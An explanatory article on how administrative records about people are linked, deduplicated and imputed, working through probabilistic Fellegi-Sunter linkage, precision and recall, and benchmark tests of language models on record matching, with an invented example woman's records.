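# Language models that link, merge and fill in citizen records: how errors spread and how to check them

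## Administrative records and the three operations performed on them

Administrative records are the records public bodies keep about people in order to run services, such as collecting tax, treating patients and paying benefits. Over the years people move house and change their names, and clerks mistype things, so a government can end up with several versions of one person's record. Three operations help reconcile them. Record linkage means deciding which records in different files belong to the same person. Deduplication is record linkage within a single file, to find repeated entries for one person. Imputation means filling in a missing or rejected value with an estimate. Clerks, fixed rules and statistical software have done this work for decades. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now starting to do part of it.

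A register is a maintained set of administrative records that other public bodies treat as authoritative, such as a national population register. A draft UN handbook on register-based censuses uses a looser definition: any systematic collection of data on individual units that its keepers can update. The handbook also distinguishes base registers, which record the stock of the population and its identifying details for the whole administration, from statistical registers, which statisticians make by processing administrative ones. Errors in a base register spread to other offices that copy them, whereas errors in a statistical register should affect only the published figures.

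### Why one person has many records

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing population estimates for England and Wales based on files that other bodies collect for their own purposes. ONS's *Quality overview of data sources used in mid-2024 admin-based population estimates* (2025) covers NHS patient registrations, two school censuses, college and university student records, tax and child benefit files, hospital and emergency department data, prison records and death registrations. A thirty-year-old who went to a state school and a university, has a job and once broke an arm probably appears in half a dozen of them.

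Files are easy to join when each person has the same number in all of them. In the Scandinavian countries, health care, courts, tax, army and schools all use the same personal identity number, and *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) reports that linkage there is nearly free of error. Elsewhere, each branch of government tends to issue its own number. In the UK, the tax and benefit authorities use the National Insurance number, the English health service uses the NHS number, Scotland has a separate health number, and education data do not reliably include any of these. Without a common number, whoever links two files must rely on name, date of birth, sex and address.

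Marta Hughes, an invented example, was Marta Nowak until she married. She was born on 7 March 1984 and lives at 3 Station Road, and her country issues separate numbers for tax, health and benefits. Four of the entries below are hers, and the last belongs to someone else.

| Entry | Name | Date of birth | Address | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Marta Nowak | 7 March 1984 | 14 Mill Lane | not collected |
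| Health, entry A | Marta Hughes | 7 March 1984 | 3 Station Road | blank |
| Health, entry B | Martha Nowak | 7 March 1984 | 14 Mill Lane | White, other |
| Benefit | Marta Hughes | 7 May 1984 | 3 Station Road | blank |
| Benefit (stranger) | Marta Nowak | 7 March 1986 | 60 Quarry Road | blank |

### How identifiers go wrong

Disagreements like these are ordinary. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* compares the records of 126,904 people in two record systems of one English NHS trust. Both systems stored the NHS number, so the researchers could match entries without relying on names. Birth dates differed for 0.49% of people, and in 93% of those cases only one of the day, month or year differed, as in Marta's benefit entry. Forenames differed for 2.4%. Surnames differed for 4.9% overall, but the rate was 6.8% for women and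 2.2% for men, presumably because of married names. Among people with a single postcode in each system, the two postcodes differed for 31%.

Many of those differences are real changes, not errors. A date of birth cannot change, so 0.49% is the closest figure here to a pure error rate. At that rate, two files covering the same 60 million people would give different birthdays for about 300,000 of them.

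Addresses go out of date because UK law requires people to report a move only to the driver-licensing authority, as Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues point out in *Strategies for ascertaining timing of address changes in administrative data*. They cite a study of six London general practices in which nearly 40% of patients registered a new address more than six months late, and 7% more than three years late. Unreported moves also affect the NHS's central patient database. According to ONS, it holds about 85 million records, of which somewhat over 60 million belong to people currently registered with a general practitioner. ONS sets aside around 15 million as unlikely to be residents, but people who emigrate without telling the NHS can stay in the file. Typing up paper forms introduces further errors.

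Some records lack basic details. In Brazil's birth records for 2015, about 2.6 million of 3.0 million entries had no valid name for the baby, according to *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*. Worse, an office may fill a gap with a placeholder that looks like real data. Koumarianos, Lefebvre and Malherbe (2024) warn in *Record Linkage*, an article from the French statistics office, that clerks very often enter 1 January when they do not know a birth date. Unrelated people born on different days then have the same birthday in the file.

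### Marta's records linked, deduplicated and filled in

Suppose an official wants to know which taxpayers draw benefits, and links the two files with a rule that joins entries if they share a forename, a surname and at least two of the three parts of the birth date. The rule joins Marta's tax entry to the stranger's benefit entry, because the names agree and only the birth year differs. This is a false match, which treats records of different people as one person's. The rule also fails to join her tax entry to her own benefit entry, because the surname there is Hughes. This is a missed match, which leaves one person's records unlinked.

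Real systems are usually less crude. Many give each pair a match probability, a stated chance that the two records belong to the same person, which they calculate by weighing each field that agrees or disagrees. Doubtful pairs may go to clerical review, in which trained people judge them by eye. Comparing every possible pair is impractical, since two files of 60,000 entries each make 3.6 billion pairs, as Koumarianos and colleagues calculate. The usual remedy is blocking, which means comparing only records that share some feature, such as year of birth. Marta's benefit entry has the wrong month but the right year, so the software still compares it with her other record. If the clerk had typed 1948 instead of 1984, the software would never have compared the two records and so could not have linked them, however good its scoring.

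Deduplication concerns the health file. Entry B dates from a night in the emergency department, when a receptionist copied Marta's details from an old card. Deciding that A and B are the same woman does no damage by itself, but merging them can. A merge replaces several records judged to be the same person's with one, so a person or program must choose which name and address to keep. For its population estimates, ONS keeps the most recent or most relevant entry. Entry B is the newer one, so a simple newest-wins rule would give Marta a misspelt forename, her former surname and an address she has left. Provenance, the stored history of a value (its source, who or what changed it, when and why), protects against this. With it, a clerk can trace the old address to the emergency visit and restore the right one.

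Imputation would fill the blank for ethnicity in entry A. Researchers in Scotland had the same gap in data on hospital admissions between 2009 and 2015, and *A Scoping Review of Approaches to Improving Quality of Data* describes their solution. They first applied each patient's most recently recorded ethnicity to all of that patient's admissions, which cut the share of episodes without one from 24% to 15%. They then divided the remaining 15% among ethnic groups in the proportions known for people of the same age and sex. If the deduplication was right, the first step is enough for Marta, because entry B lists her as "White, other". This step copies a value rather than estimating one. If entry B had also been blank, the second step would have assigned her to a group based on the ethnic proportions among women her age, which is a reasonable way to complete a table of admission rates but a poor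 way to complete her medical record.

Offices also edit their files, checking values against rules and changing those that fail. A birth date in the future fails, for example, and the NHS trust's systems contained some. But no such rule would catch 7 May 1984, because it is a valid date. Corrections can affect many records at once. Fox Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026) reports that the US Social Security Administration has corrected nearly 50 million.

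### Counting the errors

The possible outcomes of a linkage fit in a two-by-two table. Koumarianos and colleagues give an example with two files of five people each, which makes 25 possible pairs, four of them true matches. Their imaginary method links three pairs.

| | Records of the same person | Records of different people |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 2 correct links | 1 false match |
| Not linked | 2 missed matches | 20 correct rejections |

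Precision is the share of the links made that are correct, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Recall is the share of true links that the method found, here 2 of 4, or 50%. A method can score perfectly on either measure and still be useless. If it makes only one link and that link is correct, its precision is 100%, and if it links every record to every other, its recall is 100%.

Specificity, a term from medical statistics, is the share of non-matches that a method correctly rejects. Here it is 20 of 21, or 95%, which is higher than the other two figures. But specificity is a poor guide to linkage quality because non-matches usually far outnumber matches, as Harron (2022) explains in *Data linkage in medical research*. Suppose two files cover the same 1,000 people. Of the million possible pairs, 1,000 are matches and 999,000 are not. If a method makes 1,000 links and half of them are wrong, its precision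 and recall are both 50%, which is too low for use on a register. Yet its specificity is 99.95%, because it correctly rejected 998,500 of the 999,000 non-matches. A vendor who advertises linkage software as "99.9% accurate" may be quoting a figure of this kind.

The match rate, the share of records for which the method found a partner, is also misleading because it includes wrong matches. In the French example it is 60%, but one of the three partners is the wrong person.

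Filling in the table requires knowing the true answers. The best source is a gold sample, a set of cases where a better method has established the true answer, as the NHS number did for the 126,904 patients. Where there is no gold sample, people have to label pairs by hand, which is slow and expensive.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model is a program that learns to predict which words come next from a very large body of text. With enough text and some further training, it can follow instructions in plain language, often without examples of the particular task. Its advantage over older software is general knowledge. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares two pairs of names by the similarity of their spellings. Robert and Roberta score 0.97, although they are very likely two people, while Robert and Bob score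 only 0.50. Many Roberts on the web are called Bob, so a model trained on web text can learn to link the two names.

A model working on Marta's records could judge whether two entries belong to the same woman. It could standardise text, for instance by converting the job title she typed on a form into an official occupation code. It could propose merging the two health entries and draft the combined record. It could guess her missing ethnicity from her name, but it may well guess differently for "Marta Hughes" and "Martha Nowak", though both names are hers. It could also tidy the free-text notes on her benefit claim, but dropping the words "she reports that" would present an allegation as a fact.

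Dasanaike tested the first, second and fourth of these jobs on research data. The best models correctly identified the ethnicity of up to 83.8% of people in US voter files, compared with 78.0% for an established method that uses names and neighbourhoods. Even the best result put about one voter in six in the wrong group.

### Errors in a total and errors in a case

How much such an error rate matters depends on how the record is used. When an office combines many records into a statistic about a group, errors in opposite directions may cancel out. ONS expects this for students who change their term-time address just after registering. If the moves follow no pattern, it says, the random errors will "tend to cancel out". In Harron's example, researchers who link a group of patients to death records can get the correct death rate because false and missed matches happen to be equal in number,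 even though their file lists some living people as dead and some dead people as alive. This averaging works only when errors have no pattern, but surnames disagree three times as often for women as for men.

In casework use, the record feeds a casework decision, which is an official decision about one person, such as granting, stopping or reclaiming a benefit. Errors don't offset each other here, because each one affects a particular person. If the benefit office acts on the false match between Marta and the stranger, it will find Marta's salary beside the stranger's claim and may stop the stranger's payments. Overpaying another claimant by the same amount would not help the stranger.

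Which error is worse depends on how the linked records are used. Harron contrasts a system that gives patients drugs based on linked records, where a false match could deliver the treatment to the wrong person, with invitations to health screening, where a few letters sent in error are acceptable if more people are reached. Koumarianos and colleagues observe that operational users mostly aim to avoid false matches. For benefits, missed matches matter too, because they can leave a claimant without the evidence that she qualifies.

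A low error rate is little comfort to the person whose record is wrong, as a UK immigration case shows. In January 2024 the Home Office changed its immigration database, and some people's records ended up joined to other people's. *Immigration*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Pursglove, 2024), reported that this affected around 46,000 records, or 0.02% of the total. Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man*, the lawyers' own account, describes a man whom the authorities confused with a deportee and kept out of the country for seven months. His lawyers had to show that he had been studying at university and going to the gym while the real deportee was in prison or immigration detention. They think the database change was the likely cause, though the investigation was still open when they wrote.

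Conventional matching caused the Home Office fault, and most of the public failures known so far also come from fixed rules and older statistical software, not language models. The evidence on language models comes mostly from benchmarks like Dasanaike's, where a wrong link lowers a score but nobody loses a payment or a visa.

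## How probabilistic linkage decides that two records are one person

The rule that joined Marta Nowak's tax entry to a stranger's benefit claim counted agreements but ignored how easily two strangers could agree by chance. Probabilistic linkage takes that chance into account. Fellegi and Sunter set out the standard version in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their method, which uses no language model, sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links, and leaves the possible links for clerks to decide. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, a simulation of Germany's planned 2031 count, report that it still generally comes out best when researchers compare linkage methods.

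### Choosing which pairs to compare

Two files of a million people each make a trillion possible pairs, so linkage begins with blocking, which means comparing only records that share certain values. Requiring the same full birth date leaves about 40 million pairs if birthdays are spread evenly over 25,000 dates, or about 68 years. The Ministry of Justice's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime*, a tutorial for the UK ministry's free linkage software, Splink, suggests no more than about 20 million for a laptop. Common values are the main cause of high pair counts. If a rule compares records with the same city and first initial, 10,000 Londoners in one file whose first names start with J make nearly 50 million pairs.

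Blocking treats every pair it leaves out as a non-link without comparing the records. Fellegi and Sunter showed that this slightly reduces false matches, because some of the excluded pairs would have been wrongly linked, but increases missed matches. Their example was blocking on a code for the sound of the surname. Software that did this would never compare Marta Nowak's tax entry with Marta Hughes's benefit entry.

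The usual remedy is to run several blocking rules and compare any pair that satisfies at least one of them. The ministry recommends between three and ten. If one rule requires the same forename and birth date and another requires the same email address, they miss a true pair only when the email and either the forename or the birth date differ. Marta's tax and benefit entries differ in surname, address and month of birth, so pairing them would require a looser rule, such as the same forename and year of birth.

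### What an agreement is worth

The software then compares each remaining pair field by field. Two probabilities, m and u, determine how much an agreement counts. m is the chance that a field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and addresses and clerks make typing errors. u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Strangers have the same sex about half the time, so u for sex is about 0.5, and agreement on it can at most double the odds of a match. Strangers rarely share a birthday, so agreement on that can raise the odds much more.

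Suppose two files each cover the same million people. If we draw one record at random from each, the prior odds that they belong to the same person are about one to a million. Suppose both records have the same surname, shared by one person in a thousand, with m at 0.95 and u at 0.001. This agreement is 950 times as likely for a true pair as for records of two different people. If the birth dates also agree, with m at 0.97 and u at 1 in 25,000, the ratio for that field is 24,250. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 23 to 1 in favour of a match, or a match probability of 96%.

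Counting people gives the same answer. About 1,000 people in the second file have the surname, and with 25,000 possible dates of birth, an average of 0.04 strangers (1,000 / 25,000) share both the surname and the date of birth. The right person's record agrees on both fields 92% of the time, so the odds of a match are 0.92 to 0.04, or 23 to 1. If one person in a hundred has the surname, there are 10,000 namesakes, and an average of 0.4 strangers share both fields. The odds then drop to 2.3 to 1, a match probability of only 70%.

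Linkage software usually adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves. Each logarithm, log₂(m/u), is called the field's weight. For the rare surname, the weights are 9.89 for the name and 14.57 for the birth date. Adding these to −19.93, the logarithm of the prior odds, gives 4.53, which corresponds to odds of about 23 to 1 (2 to the power 4.53). When the records disagree on a field, the ratio becomes (1−m)/(1−u) and the weight is negative. If the field is blank in either record, Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give it a weight of zero.

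The table extends the example to more fields. The figures are illustrative, but the surname and address error rates are close to those of the NHS trust whose two systems differed on 4.9% of surnames and 31% of postcodes.

| Comparison | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare surname (1 in 1,000) agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 |
| Common surname (1 in 100) agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
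| Surname differs | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| Forename (1 in 100) agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Forename differs | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 1 in 25,000 | 24,250 | +14.6 |
| Birth date differs in one part only | 0.028 | 1 in 230 | 6.4 | +2.7 |
| Address agrees | 0.7 | 1 in 500,000 | 350,000 | +18.4 |
| Address differs | 0.3 | about 1 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

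How strongly a nearly correct birth date counts as evidence depends on the quality of the file. In the table, 3% of true pairs have different birth dates, and a date with one wrong part is mild evidence for a match. In the NHS trust, only 0.49% of true pairs had different birth dates. At that rate the ratio would fall to about 1, so a date with one wrong part would not be evidence either way.

Names also need grades between "same" and "different". Most software scores the similarity of two spellings from 0 to 1. In *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai treat names scoring above 0.94 as nearly identical and those scoring from 0.88 to 0.94 as similar, so Smith and Smithson count as similar, while Smith and Martinez, at 0.55, count as different. These scores compare only spelling. As Dasanaike points out, a name in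 another script, an abbreviation or a name typed into the wrong box therefore counts as a disagreement. Language models might close this gap.

### Estimating m and u without knowing the answers

An office doesn't know in advance which pairs are true matches, so it has to estimate m and u from the files themselves. Estimating u is easy. Nearly all pairs drawn at random belong to different people, so the share of random pairs that agree on a field is close to u. The Ministry of Justice's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* recommends at least 10 million random pairs for large files.

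Estimating m is harder, because it describes true pairs. The usual technique is expectation maximisation. The software starts with rough values of m and uses them to give each pair a match probability. It then recalculates m for each field as the share of pairs that agree on it, weighting each pair by its match probability. It repeats these two steps until the values settle, which takes 12 rounds in the ministry's tutorial on a small file of made-up people.

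This works because some fields can be used to check others. Pairs that agree on forename, birth date and email address are almost all true matches, so how often their surnames disagree shows how unreliable surnames are. Fellegi and Sunter showed in 1969 that three independent fields are enough, because counts of how often pairs agree on different combinations give seven equations for seven unknowns (three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches). A run that blocks on a field can't estimate m for that field, since every pair it compares agrees on it. The tutorial therefore blocks on names to estimate m for birth dates, then on birth dates to estimate m for names.

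The prior odds still require some judgement. The tutorial's analyst writes a few strict rules that should find almost only true pairs and guesses that they catch 70% of all true pairs. Splink then scales up the count. If the rules catch only 35%, every pair's prior odds should be about twice as high.

According to Dasanaike, the two most widely used programs for probabilistic linkage are Splink and fastLink. Enamorado and colleagues wrote fastLink. The Ministry of Justice built Splink because, according to its *Data First (Splink)*, none of the existing packages it tried, including fastLink, could handle the tens or hundreds of millions of records in government files. Germany's statistics office also uses Splink, and Cleaton, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *A case study of using Splink*, ran it on the census of England and Wales to find people who had responded twice. The US Census Bureau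 has its own program, BigMatch, which its *Record Linkage & Machine Learning* says generally outperforms open-source rivals.

Probabilistic linkage is used in casework as well as statistics. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* lists a weekly run that refreshes files for statistical analysis, and also a use in the courts, where staff search for the probation records of people about to appear. A false match there could put someone else's history in front of the court.

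### Two thresholds and the pairs in between

Take the two files of a million people again, and suppose for simplicity that every surname and every forename belongs to one person in a hundred. The weights then sort the trillion pairs like this:

| What agrees | Pairs of the same person | Pairs of different people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date and both names | 875,000 | 4,000 |
| Birth date and one name | 92,000 | 792,000 |
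| Both names, not birth date | 27,000 | 100 million |
| Birth date only | 2,400 | 39 million |
| One name or nothing | 2,900 | all the rest |

An office that links only the pairs in the top row gets a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 87.5%. Lowering the threshold to include the second row raises recall to 97% but reduces precision to 55%. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because the second row's 92,000 true pairs look exactly like its 792,000 false ones in the available fields.

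Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The office decides what rates of false matches and missed matches it can accept, then ranks the possible outcomes of a comparison by m/u. It declares links from the top of the ranking down until it reaches the accepted rate of false matches, and non-links from the bottom up until it reaches the accepted rate of missed matches. Clerks review the pairs that fall between the two thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs to review. Intuitively, each outcome declared a link adds some true matches and some false ones, and ranking by m/u puts first the outcomes that add the most true matches for each false one. The proof assumes that m and u are known, and Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, points out that in practice the weights rest on assumptions the files may not satisfy.

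The permitted rate of false matches has to be tiny, because it applies to every pair of different people. Two files of a million people each produce a trillion pairs, so an error rate of one in a million would give about a million false matches.

Reviewing the middle band by hand is expensive. In the table, that band might be the second row, which holds 884,000 pairs. The software can settle some of these if neither file contains duplicates, by allowing each record only one partner and discarding a weak candidate when a stronger one exists. For the remaining pairs, Schnell and Weiand estimate that any case needing more than a glance takes a clerk at least 15 minutes. At that rate, 450,000 doubtful cases, a number they consider realistic for a single German register, would take 66 people a year and cost about €3.6 million. The Office for National Statistics' *Joined up data in government*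 (2021) warns that hashing, which replaces names with scrambled codes to protect privacy, makes clerical review impossible and removes the resemblance between names such as Jon and Jonathan.

A stricter threshold also changes who gets linked. Chaudhary (2026), in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, used a probabilistic name-and-address matcher on North Carolina's voter rolls to look up whom each voter lived with. At stricter thresholds, fewer voters matched and the households the matcher returned were more accurate, mainly because the voters who still matched had not moved.

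### What each error costs

An office that must either link two records or leave them separate should link them when the match probability exceeds F/(F+M), where F is the harm from a false match and M the harm from a missed one. If a false match is a hundred times as bad as a missed one, as it might be when a hospital uses the linked record to decide which drugs to give, the threshold is about 99%. If a missed match is ten times as bad as a false one, as it might be for screening invitations, the threshold is about 9%. So it can be right to link two records for screening but not for prescribing.

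In 1968, Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* applied this to a magazine publisher's subscription orders. The publisher's staff estimated that linking an order to the wrong subscriber cost $6.01 and failing to link it to the right one cost $2.59. If the only options were to link or not to link, the threshold would be a 70% probability of a match, almost exactly the probability for the pair with the common surname. Tepping also included the cost of acting provisionally while someone checked. The cheapest policy was then to link outright above 92%, link provisionally and check from 64% to 92%, treat the records as separate but check from 19% to 64%, and reject the link below 19%. The range of probabilities that call for checking therefore also depends on the costs, and cheaper checking would widen it.

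The costs of linkage errors are much harder to put in dollars for a benefit or immigration office, and Tepping admitted that estimates of the less tangible losses might be largely judgement. But an office that picks a threshold implicitly sets a ratio between the cost of a false match and the cost of a missed one. German official statisticians customarily give false matches more weight. Schnell and Weiand did the same when they ran Splink on a synthetic population of 80 million. With no shared identity number in the records, average precision stayed above 99.9% at every level of data quality they tried. Recall ranged from 99.3%, with good data and many fields, down to 90.8%, with poor data and only names, sex and date of birth. For a register covering half the population or more, there were between 500,000 and a million missed matches even under favourable assumptions.

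### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Adding up weights is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that when two records belong to different people, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. Members of one household break this assumption, and twins break it badly. Suppose Marta Nowak had a twin sister, Anna, living with her. Their records would agree on a rare surname, birth date and address, and differ only in forename. By the first table, the odds that they are one person would be about 400,000 to 1. The calculation counts the three agreements as separate coincidences, when they all have a single cause.

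If the software has no grade for similar names, Marta's tax entry and the hospital's entry for "Martha Nowak" get exactly the same sum as the entries of two twins, though the software decides correctly about Marta. Grading the forenames helps to separate the two cases, but parents of twins sometimes choose similar names.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would withstand such departures from independence as long as the files held enough identifying information. Later results are mixed. Enamorado and colleagues cite several studies in which dependent fields led to poor linkage, and offer a version of fastLink that relaxes the assumption. *FlexRL* (2026), which presents a new R package, reports a harsher test on Italian survey data, where the fields identify people only weakly and some, such as occupation and sex, are related. On its default settings, fastLink made 467 correct links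 and 850 false ones, and missed 431. That is one run on one region's data, but a precision of 35% suggests that the method performs poorly without good identifiers.

Identifiers that change cause the opposite error. Marta's tax and benefit entries agree on her forename and two parts of her birth date, but disagree on surname and address. The table gives them a match probability of about nine in a million, compared with about 15% for her tax entry and the stranger's benefit entry. Either threshold used for benefits would probably reject both pairs, so the probabilistic method avoids the false match that the simple rule made. But it ranks the stranger's benefit entry far above Marta's own. Independence also fails here among true pairs, because Marta changed her name and address when she married, and the sum counts that one event as two separate pieces of evidence against a match.

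Her health records might have connected the two entries. The tax entry matches health entry B, which has her old name and address, and the benefit entry matches health entry A, which has the new ones. If the hospital knows that A and B are the same patient, then the tax and benefit entries must both be hers, even though comparing them directly almost rules out a match. The Census Bureau's researchers describe such contradictions as a general weakness of linking pairs in isolation. Offices deal with them by adding rules for combining the pairs. Methods that consider all the files at once avoid them, but the computation becomes extremely hard as files grow.

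The match probability can also mislead. In simulations by Enamorado and colleagues, fastLink estimated its false-match rate well when the two files had many people in common, but substantially underestimated it when only 20% of the people in one file also appeared in the other. Comparing only people born within a year of each other improved the estimates without fully correcting them. An office linking a small list of claimants to a national register has the same problem of low overlap, and would need to check its error rate against a gold sample.

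### How exact-match rules compare

An exact-match rule, such as "link if forename, surname and birth date are identical", amounts to a fixed and rather strict threshold. In the example, it links only the top row of the second table. The rule takes little computation, and a clerk can explain to a claimant in one sentence why it joined two records, which is harder to do with a sum of logarithms.

An extra field can only make an exact rule miss more people, but it usually makes the weighted sum more accurate. Requiring the address to agree as well cuts the rule's recall from 87.5% to about 61%, because nearly a third of true pairs have different addresses. Under the probabilistic method, two records that agree on both names and the birth date but not the address still have odds of about 66 to 1 in favour of being the same person. When Enamorado and colleagues merged two nationwide US voter files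 of over 160 million records each, fastLink found a partner for about 95% of voters, roughly 30 percentage points more than exact matching, though some of the partners it found will be wrong. The UK Ministry of Justice rejected rules for Data First, its programme of linked justice data for researchers, because they tended to miss many true links and became unmanageable in large numbers.

Offices often combine exact and probabilistic linkage. Schnell and Weiand linked identical records first and ran Splink only on the rest. A shared identity number would make most of this unnecessary, and Germany is adding its tax number to about 50 registers for that purpose. But adding the number to old records itself requires record linkage, using names and birth dates. In the first pilot, on the national weapons register, only about 90% of the people listed could be given a number.

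## How language models link records, and how accurately

Probabilistic linkage compares names only by their spelling, but a language model can read both records as text and use what it has learned about names. Researchers have asked a model whether each pair of records matches, used models to search a file for a record's most likely match, and kept probabilistic linkage but given a model only the uncertain pairs.

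### Asking a model about each pair

In the simplest design, software turns each record into a line of text and puts two lines into a prompt, with a question about whether they describe the same person. It then treats the model's reply as a link or a non-link. Some systems also use the probability the model gave to the word "yes" as a match probability.

Judging pairs of records with a language model is slow. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage*, by Beheshti, Gondara and colleagues, tested several models on records from the Missouri Cancer Registry. Llama-3.3-70B, a large model that anyone can download, took 30 minutes to judge 2,736 pairs on one workstation. At that speed, 20 million pairs, which the UK Ministry of Justice considers a reasonable load for Splink on a laptop, would take about five months.

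So language models need blocking too. Shah, Patiyara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Record Linkage in the Age of Large Language Models*, measured how much it helps, with part of their funding from the US Census Bureau. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, which means training it further on pairs with known answers, and ran it with and without blocking. They scored the results by F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

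F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The imaginary method in the French example has a precision of 67% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 57%. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a method cannot score well by making one safe link or by linking everything.

On North Carolina voter files, blocking raised F1 from 93.3% to 99.7% and cut the running time from 71 hours to 19 minutes. On a simulated population of Michigan with scanning errors in the names, it raised F1 from 9.2% to 94.3%. This is probably because, without blocking, almost all the pairs compared belong to different people, which creates far more chances for false links. Blocking can also lose matches. On a file based on US death records, it lowered the F1 of BERT, an older and smaller model, from 100% to 89.6%. Shah and colleagues didn't run Splink or fastLink on the same files, so their results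 don't show whether the language model beats the older method.

Beheshti and colleagues made that comparison on real patients' records, matching the registry's file of about 52,000 cancer patients against about 27,000 pathology reports from 2021. Match*Pro, a probabilistic program, proposed 52,917 pairs, and experienced annotators marked 2,356 of them as matches. Match*Pro's decisions were wrong on 17 pairs. The researchers then gave the same pairs to language models, some fine-tuned on 58,383 hand-labelled pairs from 2022.

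| Model | Fine-tuned: false matches | Fine-tuned: missed matches | Not fine-tuned: false matches | Not fine-tuned: missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 6 | 2,450 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 839 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 11 | 0 | 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not tested | not tested | 14 | 65 |

Every fine-tuned model in the table made fewer errors than Match*Pro, and every model without fine-tuning made more. Without fine-tuning, the two smallest models made such different errors that an office could not have judged one by testing the other. Mistral-7B made more false matches than there were true matches to find, while Llama-3.1-8B made no false matches but missed more than a third of the true ones.

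The improvement from 17 errors to 6 is small, given that it took 58,000 hand-labelled pairs. The test also undercounts every system's missed matches, because the annotators saw only the pairs that Match*Pro had proposed. If Match*Pro never paired a patient's two records, that missed match isn't counted for any system.

### Searching for the likeliest partner

EnsembleLink, a free program by the Harvard political scientist Noah Dasanaike, avoids asking about every pair. It searches a file as a search engine would, and needs no labelled examples to do so. For each record that needs a partner, the October 2026 version works like this:

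1. It writes every record as a line of text with the field names included, such as forename Marta, surname Nowak, birth year 1984.
2. An embedding model converts each line into a long list of numbers, and lines with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program takes the 30 records in the other file whose numbers are closest.
3. A second search takes the 30 records that share the most short runs of letters. The embeddings can find "Oklahoma City" for "OKC", and the letter search can find "Montgomery" for "Montegomery".
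4. Four scorers rate these candidates, of which there are at most 60. One scorer is a pair of rerankers, small language models that read the record and a candidate together and output a score. Another uses the closeness of the embeddings, and the other two measure spelling.
5. The program adds up the four ratings and picks the highest total. If the total falls below a cutoff, it makes no link.

The program has no correct matches to learn from, so it weights each scorer by how often it agrees with the group. The weight is the square of the share of records on which the scorer's first choice is also the group's most common first choice. A scorer that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.81, and one that agrees 30% of the time gets 0.09. When the names are in different alphabets and the program doesn't convert them, the spelling scorers agree with the rest less often and so get little weight.

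All the models run on the user's own computer, so no personal data has to leave the office. Finding matches for 1,000 voters in a file of a million took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

The first version, *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026), used only one reranker and always linked each record to its highest-ranked match. It found the right voter record for 99.0% of a sample of Californian election candidates, compared with 23.0% for fastLink. The candidates' names were often informal, such as Tim Flynn for Timothy Bryant Flynn. But every candidate in the test had a voter record to find, and the labelled set contained only 494 pairs.

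### EnsembleLink's results on voters and on other records

The October paper tests the newer version on more kinds of data. Dasanaike took 2,000 North Carolina voters whose address had changed between 2023 and 2025. Each method had to find them among a million voters using only name and birth year, and Dasanaike checked the matches against the state's voter numbers. Other tests match records of companies, video games, music albums, academic papers and products, in a clean form and in a "hard" form with added noise. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent.

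| Test | EnsembleLink | Splink | fastLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| Voters who moved, a fifth of them absent from the file | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Companies, games, albums, papers and products | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| The same, hard versions | 83.2 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| Names of people, organisations and places, from six languages to English | 75.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

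EnsembleLink and Splink differ by a tenth of a point in the first row, which is far too small to mean anything in a test of 2,000 people. Averaging the similarity of the spellings scored 96.9. When names and birth years are in a standard format, they already contain most of the evidence, so a model that is better at reading text adds little. Dasanaike also tried stronger rerankers and embedding models, which changed the voter result by less than a point.

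The language models help where the same thing can appear in very different words or alphabets. The hard versions contain no records of people, so the 17-point lead over Splink is better evidence about product catalogues and business registers than about population registers. The last row does include people, and is relevant to an office that holds some names in Arabic or Cyrillic script and others in Latin letters. For that row, Splink and fastLink compared the letters directly, which can hardly work across different alphabets. Converting the names to Latin letters before comparing spellings scored 35.0, less than half of EnsembleLink's score.

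Dasanaike also altered voter records in one way at a time to see which differences matter. EnsembleLink was the only method that handled swapped forenames and surnames, or whole names entered in one field with the surname first. All the methods did about equally well with dropped middle names and light spelling errors. Surprisingly, Splink and fastLink were four to six points better on nicknames, although nicknames are the standard example of language models' knowledge. Splink also did better on replaced surnames when the records had only names and birth year. Marta's records differ in this way, and a model cannot tell from the text of "Nowak" and "Hughes" that she married.

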